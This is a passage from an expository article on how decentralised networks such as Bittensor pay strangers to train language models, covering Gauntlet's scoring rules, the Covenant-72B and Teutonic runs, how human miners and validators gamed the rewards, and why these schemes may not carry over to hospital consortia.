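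But the simulated clients also used the inflated thresholds when deciding whether to take part, so they behaved like honest clients with higher standards. A bluffing client would report the higher threshold, gain any extra weight it brought, and still join whenever the model met its true threshold. If all clients bluffed by 10%, the server would face the same impossible demands, but many clients might stay. The experiment does not show whether bluffing benefits a client or how much harm it does.

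## Deployed training networks that pay for contributions

Some networks already pay strangers to train a shared model. Several of them run on Bittensor, a blockchain that creates tokens called TAO and gives them to people who do machine-learning work. Bittensor is divided into markets called subnets, each with its own task. In every subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. Validators put up their own tokens as a stake, and a larger stake gives their scores more influence. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that miners and validators each received 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and its creator received 18%. New tokens dilute the old ones, so everyone who holds TAO bears the cost.

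Miners act as clients, but they train on public web text that the network assigns, so they have no private data to protect. They work for tokens rather than for the model, which anyone can download. Free-riding here means collecting tokens without doing the training.

In an early scheme on subnet 9, each miner trained a whole model alone and only the winner earned tokens. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), this encouraged miners to hoard models, probably because publishing an improvement lets rivals start from it. A miner may therefore earn more by keeping a better model in reserve until someone else takes the lead.

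### How Gauntlet scores an update

On subnet 3, miners instead trained one model together. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the system that scored and paid them. In each round, every miner trains from the same model and uploads a compressed update to cloud storage, where all the others can read it.

1. **Fast checks.** An update must arrive within a short window and have the right format. Each miner also sends two values from each block of its model's parameters, and the validator uses them to estimate how many steps the miner's copy is out of date. More than about three steps counts as a failure.
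2. **Loss tests.** The validator picks a few miners at random and applies each one's update, on its own and with a small step, to the shared model. It measures how much the loss falls on the text assigned to that miner and on other, randomly chosen text.
3. **Skill rating.** The validator ranks these miners by their improvement on the random text and updates a running rating $r_i$ for each, using OpenSkill, a system for rating players of games.
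4. **Proof of work.** It also updates a running average of whether the miner's update helped more on the assigned text than on the random text:
$$\mu_i\leftarrow\gamma\mu_i+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\text{gain on assigned text}-\text{gain on random text}\big).$$
Failing the fast checks multiplies $\mu_i$ by 0.75.
5. **Selection.** A miner's score is $s_i=\mu_ir_i$. The 15 miners with the highest scores each get an aggregation weight of 1/15, and the rest get zero.
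6. **Payment.** Miner $i$ receives a share of the tokens equal to
$$\frac{(s_i-s_{\min})^2}{\sum_j(s_j-s_{\min})^2}.$$

The validator uses ranks because the raw fall in loss varies greatly from round to round, even for a miner that always does the same thing. Within a round, miners rank reliably higher when they process more data.

Multiplying the two measures guards against two kinds of cheating. A copied update helps no more on the copier's assigned text than on random text, so the copier's $\mu_i$, and therefore its score, stays near zero. A miner that fits its assigned text too closely gets a high $\mu_i$ but a poor rating. The test shows that an update reflects the assigned text, but not that the miner did all the work itself.

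Gauntlet pays for the measured effect of an update, so it is not harmed by false example counts, which undermine most of the payment rules in mechanism theory. However, the measurement covers only one step from the current model and does not capture later effects.

The payment formula squares each miner's margin over the lowest score to discourage people from splitting their computers among many weak miners. A miner that scores 2 above the lowest earns four times as much as one that scores 1 above it. But splitting machines evenly between two miners still earns more than running one miner if doubling the machines raises the margin by less than 41%. In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues found that a miner processing 800,000 tokens of text per round clearly outranked one processing 400,000, but they do not report how much more it would have earned.

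### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval. Validators ran loss tests on five miners per round. For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per round.

| Model | Text processed | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
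|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid miners | 100 to 200 billion tokens (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Controlled baseline | 120 billion tokens | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The two models scored almost the same on these tests of common sense and elementary science. In the first half of the run, the paid miners' model improved faster than the baseline. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards led miners to process more data or tune their training. However, nobody knows how much text the miners processed, and it may have been up to two thirds more than the baseline used. The result therefore holds per round but not necessarily per unit of computing.

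The contest may also have wasted a lot of work. About 200 GPUs took part, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet. If each GPU was a separate miner and all trained at the same time, the average included only 7.5% of their updates.

### How miners gamed the rules

Learn Bittensor describes how some miners tried to earn tokens without doing useful work. Some overfitted their assigned text, and some copied other miners' updates. Others trained well at first, then switched off their machines and kept earning from their past ratings. This is possible because a running rating lags behind a miner's current behavior. With 200 miners and five loss tests per round, a miner would be tested only once every 40 rounds on average, or about every 56 minutes at 84 seconds per round. The fast checks remove much of this delay, since an idle miner uploads nothing. They always include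 the 15 miners whose updates are averaged, and five failures in a row cut $\mu_i$ to 24% of its previous value.

In a cruder attack, which was also the most damaging, someone sent updates with extremely large values one Christmas Day. This disrupted the whole subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Learn Bittensor estimates that training tolerates only about 5% to 7.5% of bad input, compared with up to 49% dishonest participants in Bitcoin. With 15 equally weighted miners, a single miner makes up 6.7% of the average, which is already within that range.

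Gauntlet limits such attacks by scaling every selected update to the same length before averaging. It then keeps only the sign of the average for each parameter, so every parameter moves by the same amount. The scaling also removes the gain from exaggerating an update, a behavior that Chakarov and colleagues tried to deter with payments. Scaling works here because all miners draw on the same kind of text, so honest updates should have similar lengths. In a federation of hospitals, one with unusual patients may honestly send a longer update, and scaling would shrink its influence.

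Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to sabotage the scores do not detect and to a single harmful update from a miner that has not yet lost its rating. Simulated clients could have revealed the Christmas attack only if a researcher had thought of it first.

### Covenant-72B

The same team, now called Covenant AI, scaled up to a 72-billion-parameter model in September 2025. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that miners trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each miner needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which excluded most people even though the run was open in principle. Miners trained locally for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged compressed updates in about 70 seconds.

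Gauntlet averaged updates from at most 20 miners each round. A mean of 24.4 miners submitted updates per round, and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them. The others failed a check, sent poor updates or appeared to be copying. The designers calibrated rewards to usually attract a few more miners than there were places, so a newcomer could quickly replace a miner that dropped out. At least 70 different miners contributed over the run. The true number may be higher because the count is based on network identities, which can change hands.

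Even with replacement, participation fell midway through training, and the team had to hold the learning rate constant for 13,500 local steps (450 rounds) to reach its target amount of text. Meanwhile, the subnet was destroying half of the tokens meant for miners, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. Paying out those tokens might have attracted more miners, but nobody tested this.

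The table compares the model with two that were trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
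| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B came first on two of the seven tests, despite training on the least text. Its lead on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, came from the last 90 rounds, when the team switched to a curated mix of instructions, code, mathematics and other text. This phase used about 1.3% of the tokens and raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, so the score reflects the choice of text at least as much as how the network paid its miners. A fair test of the payment rule would need a second run with the same text and optimiser but with workers that simply follow the protocol, and nobody has done one at this scale.

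LLaMA-2 was released in 2023. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat old-fashioned by 2026.

Even in this run, the operators could not measure contributions exactly. At the planned 11.8 million tokens per miner per round, the average of 16.9 miners would have processed about 1.23 trillion tokens over 6,190 rounds, 12% more than the reported total. According to Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One*, the team estimates the total from the number of miners and the planned batch size, with a correction for failed uploads. When miners find a way to train faster, the team shortens the time allowed for each round.

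This response weakens the reward for efficiency. If all miners concealed their speed, they would earn the same tokens as a group for less work. But each miner still gains by outranking the others, so concealment would probably require a cartel.

### Do rewards follow performance or stake?

Lui and Sun analysed 6.7 million daily records of wallets on all 64 Bittensor subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. They calculated how strongly wallets' rewards correlated with their stake and with their performance scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The table gives the typical range across subnets.

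| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | about 0 |

They conclude that stake largely determines rewards and that performance matters little, especially for miners. Stake is also very concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards.

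The finding for validators partly follows from the payment rule, because the network pays them in proportion to their stake. The finding for miners is more surprising, since their pay is supposed to depend on validators' scores. But miners who leave their earnings in the network may accumulate stake, so high rewards would cause high stake rather than the reverse. The performance measure is also questionable, because it measures how far validators agree about a miner, not how good the miner's work is. If validators agree on a mediocre score, the miner can look trustworthy and still earn little.

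Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets, so the data don't cover the current rules or the 72-billion-parameter run. Gauntlet's payment formula does not include a miner's stake.

In Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake published the list of 15 miners to include in the average, so one wallet's owner decided the aggregation weights. Lidin and colleagues wrote that later versions could share this task. The same validator stored the copies of the model that late or lagging miners used to catch up. During the 72-billion-parameter run, validators sometimes ran out of memory, which could put miners out of sync and expose them to penalties for a problem they hadn't caused.

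### Who checks the validators

For each miner, the blockchain takes the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores and lowers any higher score to that median. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the median.

The rule rewards agreement, and copying is the easiest way to agree. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, which developed the network at the time, reports that some validators did no testing, copied others' published scores and earned at least as much as honest validators. Opentensor proposed making every validator first publish an encrypted fingerprint of its scores and reveal the scores later, so that copiers would have only old scores to work from.

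Its proof covers one round of a simple case in which the honest scores switch at random between two possibilities, so a copy of old scores is wrong half the time. If a wrong copy reduces the validator's payoff by $\varepsilon$, copying reduces it by $\varepsilon/2$ on average, and honest testing is worthwhile if it costs less than $\varepsilon/2$. When scores hardly change, old scores are almost as accurate as new ones, so copying them is rarely penalized. Gauntlet makes this weakness worse by deliberately smoothing its ratings over many rounds.

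A validator that copies others could instead delegate its tokens to an honest validator, which by default keeps 18% of the earnings. Copying therefore remains attractive until it brings in less than 82% of the usual return.

Secrecy does not help against validators who agree on false scores in advance. Whoever controls most of the stake determines a stake-weighted median, and Lui and Sun found that in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control a majority. They suggest capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile, which would raise the number of wallets needed for a majority.

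### What happened after the run

After the 72-billion-parameter model was finished, the subnet switched to a contest in optimising training code. TAO Daily reported that the subnet destroyed 95% of the miners' tokens and gave the remaining 5% to a single winner, or destroyed all of them if it detected cheating.

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network despite its nominally shared governance. Dare said Steeves had cut off the token supply to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to pressure the company. Steeves did not address the accusations in his first public replies. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, then recovered to $294.

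The incentive models in earlier sections assume that the server keeps to its payment rule. Miners on this network also had to consider whether the operators would stay and what their tokens would be worth, and a well-designed score does not protect them against either risk.

By June, subnet 3 had a new contest, Teutonic, which does not average updates. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the resulting model's page, miners repeatedly took the current best model, improved it however they liked and submitted the result. Both models then processed the same text, and the submission replaced the current best model only if its loss was lower by a statistically reliable margin of at least 0.0015. This is like federated averaging with all the weight on the winner.

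Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. Very few of these wins can be due to chance, because the test's significance level was 0.001. The 191st winner was the best model, although each of the 12 later winners beat its predecessor. The comparison text changed during the contest, so successive wins do not necessarily mean steady improvement.

Teutonic-I has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but its mean score on 11 benchmarks was 62.3%, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. This does not show that a contest works better than averaging, because miners chose their own training data and the page does not specify what they used or whether it overlapped with the benchmarks. A contest may also bring back the hoarding seen on subnet 9. If each win earns a reward, a miner that could lower the loss by 0.006 has a reason to release the improvement in several small steps.

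Steeves co-authored both the Gauntlet paper and Teutonic's technical report. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, from greyAll, is a starting point for a larger successor. It has about 110 billion randomly initialized parameters and has not been trained yet.

### From paid miners to hospitals

The evidence from these networks does not extend to consortia of hospitals or drug companies. The miners were a self-selected group who owned or rented expensive hardware and expected to profit from tokens, whereas a hospital joins mainly to get a better model. This section does not cover how these consortia set weights and rewards, or whether their members have held back data or left.

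Gauntlet would not transfer easily to hospitals. To check that a miner trained on its assigned text, the validator needs a copy of that text, and a hospital cannot hand over its records. The validator also needs its own data for the loss test, and when clients' data differ, the choice of test data determines the model.

In the earlier convex example, client 1's data favour a model of 0 and client 2's favour 1. Suppose three quarters of the validator's test data resemble client 2's and the rest resemble client 1's, and in each round the validator applies only the update that lowers the test loss more. At 0.5, client 2's update lowers the test loss and client 1's raises it, so the model moves up. Above 0.75, client 1's update is better, so the model moves back down. Training therefore settles around 0.75, however much data each client contributes. At 0.75, both clients' honest updates raise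 the test loss, so a rule that pays for improvement would pay neither of them.
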